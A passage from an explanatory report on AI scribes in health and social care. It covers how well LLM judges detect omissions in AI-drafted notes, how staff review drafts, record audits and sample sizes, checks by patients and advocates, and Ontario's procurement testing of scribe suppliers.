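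The sample limits how far these findings apply. Almost half the participants cared for someone who had had a needs assessment, but only 110 had been assessed themselves. Meers and colleagues don't claim that the sample is representative.

Participants wrote almost 46,000 words of comments. Many of those who broadly favoured the tools wanted the person being assessed to receive the summary and be able to correct it, a view the ratings couldn't capture. Their corrections could catch errors that a social worker would miss. Mrs Ellis, for example, knows better than anyone that she has stopped taking her water tablets. She could also correct a sentence that is accurate but makes her sound more independent than she feels.

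Asking people to check their own summaries would work less well for some of those most likely to have errors in their records. A man with severe aphasia may need someone to go through the summary with him. A young child would need an adult to check it for them, and in a child protection case the obvious adult may be the parent whose behaviour the record describes.

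## Whether a second model can check the first

People miss many of the errors in AI drafts, so suppliers and buyers hope that a second language model, called an LLM judge, can do part of the checking. The judge compares a draft with its source and flags problems or scores the draft. A supplier can use one to compare versions of its product, and a hospital or council can use one to monitor thousands of notes that nobody has time to read twice. A judge could also warn the worker about a suspect passage before they sign off the draft.

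LLM judges are fast and cheap. *Artificial Authority*, a review of their use in healthcare, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a judge took 22 seconds to rate a summary of a patient's records and doctors took about ten minutes. The judge's ratings agreed closely with the doctors' (0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the ratings measured general quality, and a judge can give a sensible overall rating without detecting that a summary leaves out an allergy.

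Models used as judges are fairly good at spotting what a draft has added or changed, but they often miss what it has left out. This is a serious weakness, because most audits of AI scribes find more omissions than any other kind of error.

### Five hundred pairs of notes

The most detailed test comes from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to the census by Fox and colleagues. To test whether a judge can find an omission, researchers need to know exactly what a note is missing. The team therefore had models list the facts that each mock or scripted consultation established, correct a note until it contained them, and make copies with one error each. They did not use clinicians' own reference notes because those leave out too much.

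This produced 500 pairs, each with an intact note and a flawed one. The main test used 495 of them. In 293 the flawed note lacked a fact, and in 202 it contained something added or altered. Removing a fact completely was hard. A panel of models rejected 55 of 126 attempts, mostly because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Almost a third of the facts in the intact notes appeared more than once.

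The eight judges covered every combination of three two-way choices. Each judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It answered either yes or no, or gave a score out of ten. The team either asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, with ties counting as half, so guessing at random would score 0.5. The eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The simplest design, which gave a single yes-or-no answer about whether the transcript supported the note, scored exactly 0.5 on omissions.

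A working service has only the one note, which makes the task harder. The best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged just over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the intact ones. Staff who received that many false alarms would probably start to ignore them.

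Changing the judge's instructions did not help much. Composo, the company behind the study, had told its judge that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction brought no improvement. Telling the judge to report important omissions raised the share of flawed notes it flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%. It flagged 12.1% of intact notes under every wording. A buyer would learn almost nothing about omissions from a high score given by a judge like the original one.

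### Why omissions are hard for a judge to find

A judge can check "Sleeps well" in Mrs Ellis's draft by searching the transcript for anything about sleep, and it will find nothing. But if the draft leaves out that she has stopped taking her water tablets, no sentence in it would prompt a search. A judge asked "Is anything missing?" would have to work through the transcript with nothing specific to look for, recognise that the tablets matter and then check whether the note mentions them.

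The paper draws this explanation partly from AbsenceBench, a test outside medicine that Fu and colleagues published in 2025. Models received a document and an edited copy. They were good at finding insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to find deletions. Fu and colleagues argued that models struggle with deletions because they process text by relating its pieces to one another, and a gap contains no piece to relate. Marking each place where text had been removed restored much of the lost performance, but that can't be done with a real note because anyone who knew where to put the markers would already have found the omissions.

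More computation helps only partly. When the team let one of the judges reason at length before answering, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs. But scores on added and altered content also rose, so the gap between those scores and the omission score did not close.

### Listing the facts first

If the explanation is right, a judge should do better when it has something specific to look for. The team built a process that turns one open question into many narrow ones:

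1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the important facts. In the test it found about 39 per consultation. For Mrs Ellis, one would be "has stopped taking her water tablets".
2. Another model removes facts that are unsupported, duplicated or too minor for a note, and grades the rest by importance. About 38 remained.
3. The judge checks each fact against the note and marks it as fully recorded, partly recorded or absent.
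4. A further check looks again at the facts marked as absent.
5. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is still absent.

Asking about each fact separately helped more than providing the list. An ordinary judge that was given the list but still asked for one overall score improved its paired score on omissions only from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the process, with a separate answer for each fact, scored 0.79 on the same pairs.

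The final rule, which concerns critical facts, also made a large difference. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 20.6% of the flawed notes in the subset, while flagging any note that recorded too small a share of the facts caught 7.6%. That share differed little between intact notes (95.3% on average) and notes with an omission (92.9%), because one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes it.

The second version uses a single prompt, which the team found partly by accident while using a program called GEPA to rewrite the judge's instructions automatically. The prompt told the judge to list the facts and then check each one. It performed poorly at first because the judge's reasoning allowance was too small to carry out the instruction. With a larger allowance, it detected more omissions than the longer process. The judge scores each note out of ten, and any score below ten flags the note.

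| | Fact-by-fact process | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Intact notes that it flagged (false alarms) | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The single prompt's detection and false-alarm rates are based on the majority verdict from three runs. One run alone detected slightly more omissions, but its false-alarm rate was as high as 9.8%.

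The single prompt looks better value, but its flags take more work to resolve. Given a score of nine, the social worker has to reread the whole note against the transcript. With the fact-by-fact process, she could just check whether the note mentions that Mrs Ellis has stopped her tablets, which would take a few seconds. However, the fact-by-fact process is poor at finding invented statements, because adding a false sentence doesn't remove any of the listed facts. A service that used it would also need an ordinary judge.

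### What happens with 1,000 notes

At the census's rate of 15.4%, 154 of 1,000 notes would have an omission and 846 would not. The fact-by-fact process would correctly flag 38 notes (154 × 0.246), miss 116, and wrongly flag 23 (846 × 0.027). The table also shows the counts if only 50 of the 1,000 notes had an omission.

| Notes with an omission | Method | True flags | False flags | Missed | Share of flags that are right |
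|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154 | Fact-by-fact process | 38 | 23 | 116 | 62% |
| 154 | Single prompt | 57 | 52 | 97 | 52% |
| 50 | Fact-by-fact process | 12 | 26 | 38 | 32% |
| 50 | Single prompt | 18 | 59 | 32 | 23% |

When omissions are rarer, most of the judge's flags are false, even though the judge is no worse. Staff could therefore trust the judge less after a supplier improves its scribe.

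The unflagged notes are a bigger problem. In the first example, the fact-by-fact process would leave 939 notes unflagged, and 116 of them (12.4%) would still have an omission, compared with 15.4% of notes before any check. With the single prompt, 10.9% of unflagged notes would have one. Staff who skimmed every unflagged note would take almost as much risk with each one as they would without a judge.

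The detection and false-alarm rates in these examples come from notes made for the test. They changed a great deal when the team tried both versions on 261 notes from the census. The fact-by-fact process flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which the census had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. In the 1,000-note example, the single prompt would find 131 of the 154 omissions and wrongly flag 374 other notes, so staff would have to recheck about half of the notes.

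Some of those false alarms were probably genuine omissions, because the census used a strict standard for errors. When the team lowered the threshold for a flag, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A service would have to set the threshold on its own notes, and probably again for each product, since the original threshold produced false-alarm rates of 30% to 71% across the three scribes. The content of the fact-by-fact flags was more reliable. That process flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and 34 of them had a flag that seemed to match the missing fact recorded in the census.

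### Facts that appear twice

Neither version can detect that a fact is missing from the section where it matters if the draft also states it elsewhere. Suppose a complete note lists Mrs Ellis's latex allergy under "Risks for care staff" and also mentions, under "Family and social history", that latex gloves bring her out in a rash. The draft leaves out the first entry. A judge that looks for the allergy will find the second entry and correctly mark the fact as recorded. But a home care worker who reads only the risks section may still put on latex gloves.

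The test included 57 pairs like this. The fact-by-fact process flagged none of the flawed notes, and the single prompt flagged four, about the rate at which it raised false alarms. In 55 of the 61 such pairs the team built, the surviving mention and the removed one were under different headings.

One could fairly object that nothing is really missing from these notes, since anyone who reads the whole note can find the fact. In 37 of the 61 pairs, it was still in the assessment and plan, which many readers would look at. These pairs also don't explain most of the misses. Without them, the two versions would have caught only about 31% and 44% of the notes with an omission.

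The team suggests checking each section separately, so that the judge would look for the allergy only under "Risks for care staff". Nobody has tested this on these notes. A council would also have to decide in advance where each fact belongs, which could be difficult if it has a dozen templates.

### Checking what a draft does contain

Judges do better when they check statements that are already in a draft. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system of the same name that splits a hospital summary into separate statements. For each statement, it searches the patient's record for relevant facts, up to 50 in the best versions. A judge then decides whether the record supports the statement, fails to support it or doesn't mention the subject, and gives a reason.

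The final test set, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 statements about 100 patients, each labelled by at least three clinicians. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' verdicts 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, according to HLTH (2026).

These figures don't show that VeriFact is a better checker than a doctor. The first compares the system with a group verdict, which smooths out individual mistakes, and the second compares individual clinicians with each other. The 2025 paper reported a slightly lower best result for VeriFact, 92.7%, but that was for whole sentences in AI-written summaries, while the clinicians' 88.5% was for single claims. On single claims VeriFact scored 88.8%, almost the same as the clinicians.

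Most statements in the AI summaries were true, so much of the agreement was on easy cases. When at least one clinician thought a claim was unsupported, the clinicians agreed with each other only 34% of the time, and these are the cases where staff most need help.

VeriFact also treats the patient's record as the truth. If an earlier summary turned Mrs Ellis's possible dementia into a diagnosis, the system could find support for the error in her file. It may also mark accurate new information as unsupported. If a social worker adds that Mrs Ellis winced when she stood up, nothing in the file will support that. Chung and colleagues expect accuracy to fall when clinicians edit a draft, and they say that VeriFact does not address omissions.

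Model judges are less reliable when they have no source to check against. Fox's team tested the best of their eight designs on 300 clinical texts, about half of which contained an error that doctors had labelled. With no transcript or record to consult, it caught 51.3% of the faulty texts at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

### Results from other teams

The omission test needs independent support, because Composo sells evaluation tools and designed the fact-by-fact process. The process also resembles the way the team built the test, since both begin with a model listing facts from the transcript. Two results are somewhat reassuring. A different fact-listing method, with its own prompts, achieved a similar paired score. On ten notes where the process and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a doctor who didn't know which was which sided with the process every time. But the doctor co-wrote the paper,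 and no outside clinician has confirmed that the notes needed the facts the team removed.

The main results also come from one family of OpenAI models, with reasoning turned off in the ordinary judges. The team repeated two of the eight designs with a Google model. One scored 0.68 on omissions and 0.96 on added or altered content, so omissions were still harder to detect. But that judge flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and only 2% of the intact ones, which is far more useful than any result from the OpenAI model with an ordinary prompt. Newer judges may do better still, and a service should test the one it plans to use.

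The closest independent replication is *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Johns Hopkins University. The researchers asked three models to judge, using several scoring methods, whether chatbot answers to medical questions left out anything important. With one circular comparison excluded, the judges scored 0.49 to 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is again chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, which is no better than choosing which ones to read at random. Giving the judges examples made them flag more answers but did not help them tell complete answers from incomplete ones.

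When judge models and clinicians both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge model flagged a missing warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A service that compared only the verdicts would have counted this case as a success.

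The study supports the general pattern, but not the particular detection rates. Judging what a chatbot should have added to its advice is more subjective than checking whether a note records something the patient said. The strongest model tested, GPT-5 Mini, is well behind the best current models.

Fox's team cites two other studies with similar results. In one, models reviewing lists with planted mistakes caught inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. In the other, by Dahlberg and colleagues, a judge of clinical notes reacted about half as strongly to deletions as to altered text. A study of mental health chatbots by Hussain and colleagues found the opposite, though its measure depends partly on how common each type of error is.

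The most encouraging contrary result comes from a Stanford study, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), in which senior doctors chose three essential facts for each of 30 hospital patients. Ten models then voted on whether AI-written discharge summaries included those facts. For one set of summaries, the models' combined verdicts scored 0.81 for agreement with the majority view of seven doctors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single doctor averaged 0.67. For a second set, the models' advantage over a single doctor was too small to be meaningful.

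These models detected omissions about as well as a doctor. But people had already done the hard part by deciding which facts to look for, so the result fits the explanation that judges need something specific to check. The summaries GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt included only 48% of the essential facts, and a more elaborate drafting process raised that to 65%.

Grolleau and colleagues plan to have clinicians name a few critical facts for each patient and have the models check the draft against them immediately. A social worker leaving Mrs Ellis's house could do the same by noting the water tablets, the latex allergy and the promise to ask about a grab rail. The checking model would then have a good chance of detecting if the draft omitted one of them, but it would not check for a fourth fact she had forgotten to name.

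## How to design staff review and routine record audits

Services can catch more errors without waiting for better software or new laws. They can change what staff see and do at sign-off, compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings, and give people a real chance to correct what a note says about them. Researchers have tested only a few of these measures, and apparently none in social care.

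### Review at sign-off

The table grades each measure by the evidence that it helps reviewers catch errors.

| Measure | Evidence | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Links from the draft to its source | Some | A usability study with medical records |
| Highlighting of source passages the draft may have left out | Some | A small study by the software's developers |
| Checklist of high-risk items | Indirect | Audits show where serious errors cluster, but there seems to be no test of a checklist |
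| Visible marks for unknown details | Indirect | Models can produce them, but their effect on reviewers is unknown |
| Protected review time | Indirect | Editing improves drafts, but studies haven't compared different amounts of time |
| Manager checks | Very weak | Managers' opinions, and a serious error that one manager missed |
| Attestation | None found | No published test of its effect on the catch rate |

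Ontario's Auditor General wants attestation, a compulsory confirmation that the worker has reviewed the note. It costs almost nothing. The prompt could stop someone from filing an unread draft by accident, and it records who accepted the note. But a worker who signs eight notes a day would see it about 1,800 times a year and would probably soon click it by reflex.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests ending letters with a line saying that a professional has reviewed the text and takes responsibility for it. The line is useful to the reader if it is true, but a template that adds it automatically will also put it on letters that nobody has checked.

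Attestation might work better if it required staff to think about the visit. For example, the worker could enter the person's allergies herself, and the software could compare her answer with the draft. The software could also log how long each draft stayed open, since nobody can review a two-page assessment in eight seconds. Managers could use the log to find teams with too little time for checking. If they used it to discipline people, staff might leave drafts open without reading them.

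There is better evidence for linking summaries to their sources. In *Traceable Text* (2024), readers used summaries of patients' medical records, with each passage linked to its source text. The links helped them answer questions about the records faster, and made their answers much more accurate when the summary contained hallucinations. But these readers had a reason to click because they had questions to answer, and a busy nurse may not follow the links.

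Links that nobody opens could do harm. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and trusted answers less when they checked the citations. The experiment wasn't about care notes, but a draft full of links could also look as if somebody had already verified it.

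A link should also lead to the audio where possible. If the speech recogniser has turned Cetraben, the skin cream, into cetirizine, the allergy tablet, the transcript will match the note, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

The software that Bedi and colleagues tested helps reviewers find omissions by highlighting passages in the source that seem important but are missing from the summary. Links from the draft can't do this, because an omitted fact has no sentence to link from. Clinicians found 50.4% of omissions without the software. Coverage rose to 79.0% when they used it, and reviews took no longer. The clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, which suggests that much of the gain came from the highlights themselves and would depend on staff acting on them. The test involved only three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper.

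The amount of highlighting also depends on the document. For conversations, the software highlighted an average of 15 sentences, or 29% of the transcript. For one set of discharge summaries, it highlighted 236 sentences, about two-thirds of the source, so a doctor might do just as well to reread the whole file.

The software could visibly mark any unknown detail, such as the inaudible answer behind the invented aspirin allergy, and block sign-off until the doctor fills it in. This only works if the software detects that the detail is missing, because a guess written as fact would carry no mark. If there are too many marks, staff in a hurry might clear them with guesses.

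### A checklist for high-risk items

A reviewer with two minutes should check the details where a mistake would do the most harm. Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to look closely at allergies and medicines, examinations, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and plans recorded as already carried out. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians already often change names, medication doses and details of tests or procedures. In social care, reviewers should also check risk statements and who said what, given the errors that social workers have described.

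| Item | Question for the reviewer | Error it could catch in Mrs Ellis's note |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | Is the answer recorded where care staff will look? | The latex rash is under "Family and social history" |
| Medicines | Are the names and doses right, and has she stopped taking any? | The note leaves out that she has stopped her water tablets |
| Risk statements | Did anyone say or see this, and is a risk missing? | The draft invents a mention of self-harm |
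| Examination findings | Did I observe this, or did someone tell me? | The note describes a rash as if the worker had seen it |
| Who said what | Does each opinion belong to the right person? | Her daughter's view that she isn't coping appears as a fact |
| Plans | Has anybody done this yet? | "Referral for grab rail made" |

The worker should ideally answer these questions before opening the draft. If she reads the draft first, she may tick "medicines" because the section looks complete. A few notes made as she leaves the house would give her something to compare the draft with. The list should stay short, since a 30-item version would encourage her to click by reflex, as attestation does. Even a good list may draw her attention away from whatever it doesn't cover, so she could miss an invented "sleeps well".

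### Time and managers

Staff need time for review that managers haven't already assigned to other work. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026) reports NHS England's claim that AI scribes could save two to three minutes per patient and free clinicians to see more people. A GP who saves two minutes on each of 15 patients gains half an hour. If the practice fills that half hour with three more appointments, she has three more notes to check and no extra time to do it.

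A service could set aside some of the time a language model saves so that staff can check the records it drafts, straight after each visit if possible, while the worker still remembers it. Staff will still miss some errors, and they may use the time for phone calls unless managers protect it.

Managers can catch some errors that the worker misses, such as contradictions within a report. But a manager who sees only the finished note can't tell whether the worker made the referral. In the Australian child protection case, the manager signed off the report that listed the doll as a strength. A more useful check would be to choose one or two visits a month and go through the note and transcript with the worker. That would also show the manager how the worker reviews drafts.

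### An audit that compares notes with their source

Most services already audit their records, but they usually check for the wrong things. Fairweather (2026) explains in *Who audits the AI scribe?* that ordinary audits check whether an entry has a date, an author and a plan. A note that drops the "no" from "no chest pain" would pass such an audit. NHS England expects services to audit AI-drafted notes, but Fairweather points out that nobody specifies how many to check, how often, against what source, or what error rate is acceptable.

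A service could start by keeping the recording, the AI draft and the signed note for each sampled visit. Comparing the draft with the recording gives the tool's error rate. Comparing the signed note with the recording shows which of those errors staff removed and whether they added new ones. If the drafts contained 60 errors and staff removed 24 of them before signing, the catch rate would be 40%.

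Auditors should read or listen to the source and list the important facts before they open the note. Otherwise they will tend to check what the note contains and overlook what it leaves out. Taylor and colleagues asked doctors whether a draft omitted anything the doctors would have included, which is quick but relies on memory.

Two people should review each note independently, and neither should have written it. Since clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error, they also need a written severity standard. *WER is Unaware* (2025) offers a simple one for transcription errors, with three levels:

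- cosmetic errors that don't change the clinical meaning
- errors that could cause a misunderstanding but are unlikely to cause immediate harm
- errors that could directly lead to a wrong diagnosis, the wrong treatment or a serious adverse event

A council would have to widen the top level to cover decisions about a person's safety, money, freedom or home. It would also help to include examples, as Taylor and colleagues do for each point on their scale. One example of a two out of five is a note that listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. They warn that the ratings are subjective and need local calibration, and recommend that future studies have several reviewers compare notes with transcripts.

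Auditors also need time set aside for the work. Taylor and colleagues asked each doctor to assess 20 notes. The median doctor assessed 11 despite repeated reminders, even though the form typically took only 38 seconds to fill in. Comparing a note with its source takes far longer. Unassisted clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues averaged 11.4 minutes per review. At that rate, two people who each reviewed 300 notes would need 114 hours in total.

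Software could do some of the checking. The census by Fox and colleagues cost about $530 in model fees for 565 notes, and anyone can rerun its method. But the method sends every note and transcript to two outside companies, so a service would need data agreements first. Automated checks also still miss many omissions.

### How many notes to check

If auditors find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen notes, the rate of serious errors across all notes is unlikely to be much above 1%, but it could still be about 1%. If 1% of all notes had a serious error, the chance of drawing 300 clean notes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. In a service that signs 10,000 notes a year, a 1% rate would mean 100 notes with a serious error.

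The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes. Dividing three by the number of notes gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest samples.

| Notes checked, with no serious errors found | Highest true rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Serious errors that rate would mean in 10,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
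| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Fairweather reports that the most specific published guidance on auditing notes, from the Royal College of Physicians in 2011, uses ten sets of notes as its example. Ten sets are far too few to show that an AI scribe is safe, though they may be enough to show whether a doctor dates entries properly.

These figures hold only if the auditors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the true rate could still be about 2% even when they find none in a sample of 300. The notes should also come from many workers, because 300 notes by three enthusiastic workers would mostly show how those three work.

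A random sample may include too few of the people most at risk. If a tenth of a council's service users have impaired speech, about 30 of the 300 notes will be about them, and 30 clean notes can't rule out an error rate of 9.5% in that group. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells services to confirm that a product works for people with different accents. A council could draw an extra 100 notes from each group it is worried about. It should report the results from these extra notes separately, or weight them by the group's share of all service users, so that they don't distort the overall rate.

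A software update can make earlier results out of date. Services can't always tell when the software has changed, since Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products they tested. Audits should therefore run on a regular schedule as well as after announced updates. A small audit may still miss a decline in quality. When Fox and colleagues checked 115 of their notes, the plausible range for the share containing an error was 20.5% to 36.6%. They warn that a sample this size can't distinguish between two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

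A service could get a clearer comparison by recording a set of staged visits and playing the same recordings to the scribe after each update. Any difference in the notes would then come from the update or from the scribe's ordinary variation between runs. Playing each recording several times would help separate the two.

### Keeping audio without keeping everything

Services have good privacy reasons to delete the recordings that an audit needs. NHS England's advice to information governance staff says that services could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless the service needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* put this more strongly, saying that services should typically delete them. Both versions allow an exception for monitoring, but a service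 that deletes every recording and transcript at sign-off will have none to check the summaries against.

A recording is more intrusive than a note. It may include Mrs Ellis crying, her daughter talking about her own marriage, and a neighbour who came to the door and never knew about the app. If it leaked, it could do more harm than the note made from it.

An audit of 300 notes out of 10,000 needs only 3% of the recordings, which reduces the conflict between auditing and privacy. The software could randomly choose which recordings to keep when each visit starts, and hide the choice from the worker so that she doesn't check those notes more carefully. The service could keep the recordings for a few months, let only the auditors open them, and delete them after the audit. It should tell people beforehand and respect any objections, but count them, because people who object may differ from those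 who don't. Keeping only transcripts would protect privacy better, but the auditors would miss words that the software misheard.

The other 97% of recordings still matter to anyone who disputes a note. In the case Gefen describes, the specialist corrected the false claim about psychedelic mushrooms but couldn't establish how it had got into the letter. A recording might have shown what the patient had said. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that the false claim could affect her compensation case.

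People can ask for copies of any recordings and transcripts that a service still holds, and NHS England tells services to pause deletion when they receive such a request. That right is of little use if the service deletes the recording before the person receives the note or letter. A sensible minimum would be to keep each recording for a few weeks after they receive it.

### Testing staff with planted errors

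An audit may find too few serious errors to measure how well staff catch them. If 1% of drafts contain a serious error, a sample of 300 will have about three. A planted-error test avoids this problem because the service adds mistakes to the drafts that staff review. Biro's experiment did this with doctors.

A council could have 25 social workers watch a staged home visit and then sign off a draft record of it with four planted errors, such as a missing medicine and a planned action recorded as already done. That gives 100 chances to catch an error. If the workers caught 40, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a plausible range of about 31% to 50%. The range should be somewhat wider than that, because one worker's misses tend to occur together. A worker who is rushing, for example, may miss all four errors.

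Professionals must agree that the planted errors are errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) asked a panel of 12, mostly doctors and medical students, whether mistakes inserted into medical texts were clinically meaningful. Two people reviewed each of 117 changes and agreed on 69.2% of them, but they agreed on only 36.1% of a group of 36 subtler changes. A worker who leaves a subtle planted error alone may disagree that it matters, so at least two experienced colleagues should approve each error before the test. They should also check that any information deleted to create an omission doesn't appear elsewhere in the note.

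Staff who know they are being tested in a simulation will probably read more carefully than usual, so the result is likely to overstate how many errors they normally catch. Planting errors in live drafts would be more realistic but much riskier. Even if the software removed every planted error before filing the note, a worker might already have phoned a pharmacy about a false allergy. A simulation seems the better choice for most services. Managers should use the results to improve templates and workloads, not to rank individuals, because staff who are ranked will learn to look for signs of a test.

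### The person in the note as a checker

Some patients have already caught errors that staff missed, and the public seems to care a lot about accuracy. Healthwatch England commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, and 69% said they would feel more comfortable with AI scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the output. More people were comfortable with the tools recording and summarising (45%) than with them writing letters after appointments (37%). The poll was nationally representative, but it measured attitudes, not how often patients find mistakes.

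The cases Healthwatch collected show which errors patients can be expected to notice. After a scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination", the patient heard that they had nerve damage, according to The Next Web. In another case, the record had a doctor telling a patient to continue their Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In a third, the summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

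Someone who has never taken Prozac could spot that error immediately, but few people could tell that "null" was missing from a result they had never seen. Service users are therefore likely to be better at checking their own history, medicines and wishes than technical findings. Professionals still have to compare those findings with the original report.

Patients also need to know that there is something to check. Of the 2,795 people in the poll with an appointment in the previous year, nearly 90% weren't aware of an AI scribe, either because nobody had used one or because nobody had told them. Most people (81%) wanted staff to tell them and ask for consent first. Healthwatch England recommends that services also tell people whom to contact if they find an error.

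A service could send each person a plain-language copy of their record with a phone number and two questions, "What is wrong?" and "What is missing?" When someone reports an error, staff should log it and correct every document that repeats it, including letters already sent to other services. Most people won't reply, so staff can't use the number of reports to estimate an error rate, but several similar reports in a month would be a good reason for an early audit.

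### People who cannot check alone

Letting people read their own records works best for those who read well, remember the visit and feel able to contradict a professional. A man with dementia may not remember what he told the social worker, and may accept a confidently worded summary because it looks official. A young child would have to rely on an adult, perhaps the parent whose behaviour the note describes.

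People without internet access can't read a note that exists only in an app. A printed copy or a phone call would reach many of them, but the worker should first ask how and where it is safe to make contact. A letter about domestic abuse could put someone in danger if her partner opens it.

Even people who can open their record may not get it corrected. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that their notes in the NHS App didn't match what they had meant to say. The person also said GPs ignored their communication needs, although a speech and language therapist had written to the practice twice.

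An independent advocate, whose job is to help a person express their views, could go through the draft with them and insist on corrections. Relatives may know the person better, but they can have interests of their own. Mrs Ellis's daughter might see nothing wrong with a note that puts her in charge of her mother's money. An advocate who wasn't at the visit would need the recording or transcript to know what Mrs Ellis said, which is another reason not to delete it too soon.

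Read-back needs neither literacy nor an internet connection. Before leaving, the worker reads the main points aloud and invites corrections. O'Kane and colleagues report that scribes produced a first draft in about a minute for a 15-minute consultation, so the worker could often read from the draft and catch its errors immediately. She might say, "I've got that you've stopped your water tablets and that latex gives you a rash. What have I got wrong?" Asking "What have I got wrong?" makes it easier to disagree than asking "Is that all right?"

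No published study seems to have tested read-back with AI drafts, and it could fail. People may agree with a draft to be polite or because they are tired. The worker shouldn't read out a child's disclosure in front of a parent, or anything about money in front of a relative who may be taking it, so she may need to speak to the person alone.

Services should audit a larger share of the notes about people who have no advocate and can't reliably check a note read back to them. After sign-off, an audit may be the only way to find a mistake in these people's records.

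## Purchasing tests, regulation and accountability

Buyers can test AI scribes before choosing one, and regulators can set conditions on their sale. Staff review and audits start only after a service has made its choice. The fullest public account of a purchasing test is the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published in May 2026. Evaluators found mistakes in notes from all 20 suppliers that the province later approved.

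### How Ontario tested AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved suppliers that doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists could buy from. Using the list is optional. Suppliers first declared that their products met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Those that did moved on to a scored stage, where each received the same two recordings of simulated consultations and ran them through its own product. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies then assessed the resulting notes.

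| Error in the notes | Approved suppliers, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fabrications, such as blood tests or a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key details about mental health missing in at least one of the two tests | 17 |
| Details about mental health missing in both tests | 6 |

One of the fabrications was "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. A doctor who read that later might decide not to check for a lump.

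The figures are shares of suppliers, so they can't be compared with the census by Fox and colleagues, which measured the share of notes containing errors. They also come from only two conversations, so a single unusual drug name could have caused all 12 drug errors.

On the other hand, the test may well have made the products look better than they were. Suppliers generated the notes offline, with nobody watching, and could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. If a product made a mistake in half its attempts at a recording, four attempts would give it a 94% chance of at least one clean note (1 − 0.5⁴). Suppliers signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, and the auditors don't report that anyone cheated.

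### Four per cent for accuracy

The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of the 530 points available, or about 4%, while a supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. Suppliers needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for any single criterion. A supplier that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have reached 407. A supplier with no points for its presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else to pass. The approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

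The Auditor General made five recommendations to Supply Ontario about AI scribes. The table gives the main points and the agency's replies.

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy | Disagreed, because it considers the combined weight of its mandatory and scored criteria appropriate |
| Set minimum scores for these criteria | Agreed |
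| Make users confirm in the software that they have reviewed each note | Agreed to work with suppliers on whether this is feasible |
| Obtain independent security reports every year | Agreed, and has added them to current contracts |
| Require evidence of bias testing, or do the testing itself | Agreed to require suppliers' results |
| Require live demonstrations | Agreed to consider them |

Supply Ontario has a point about weights, because a minimum score for accuracy would matter more than the weight accuracy is given. A supplier that had to pass on accuracy couldn't make up for bad notes by having a local office. But the mandatory stage that the agency cites in its defence consisted of suppliers' own declarations.

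A minimum score would also need to be based on a larger test. A product that makes a dangerous error in 10% of its notes has an 81% chance (0.9²) of making none in a test of two recordings, but only about a 4% chance in a test of 30.

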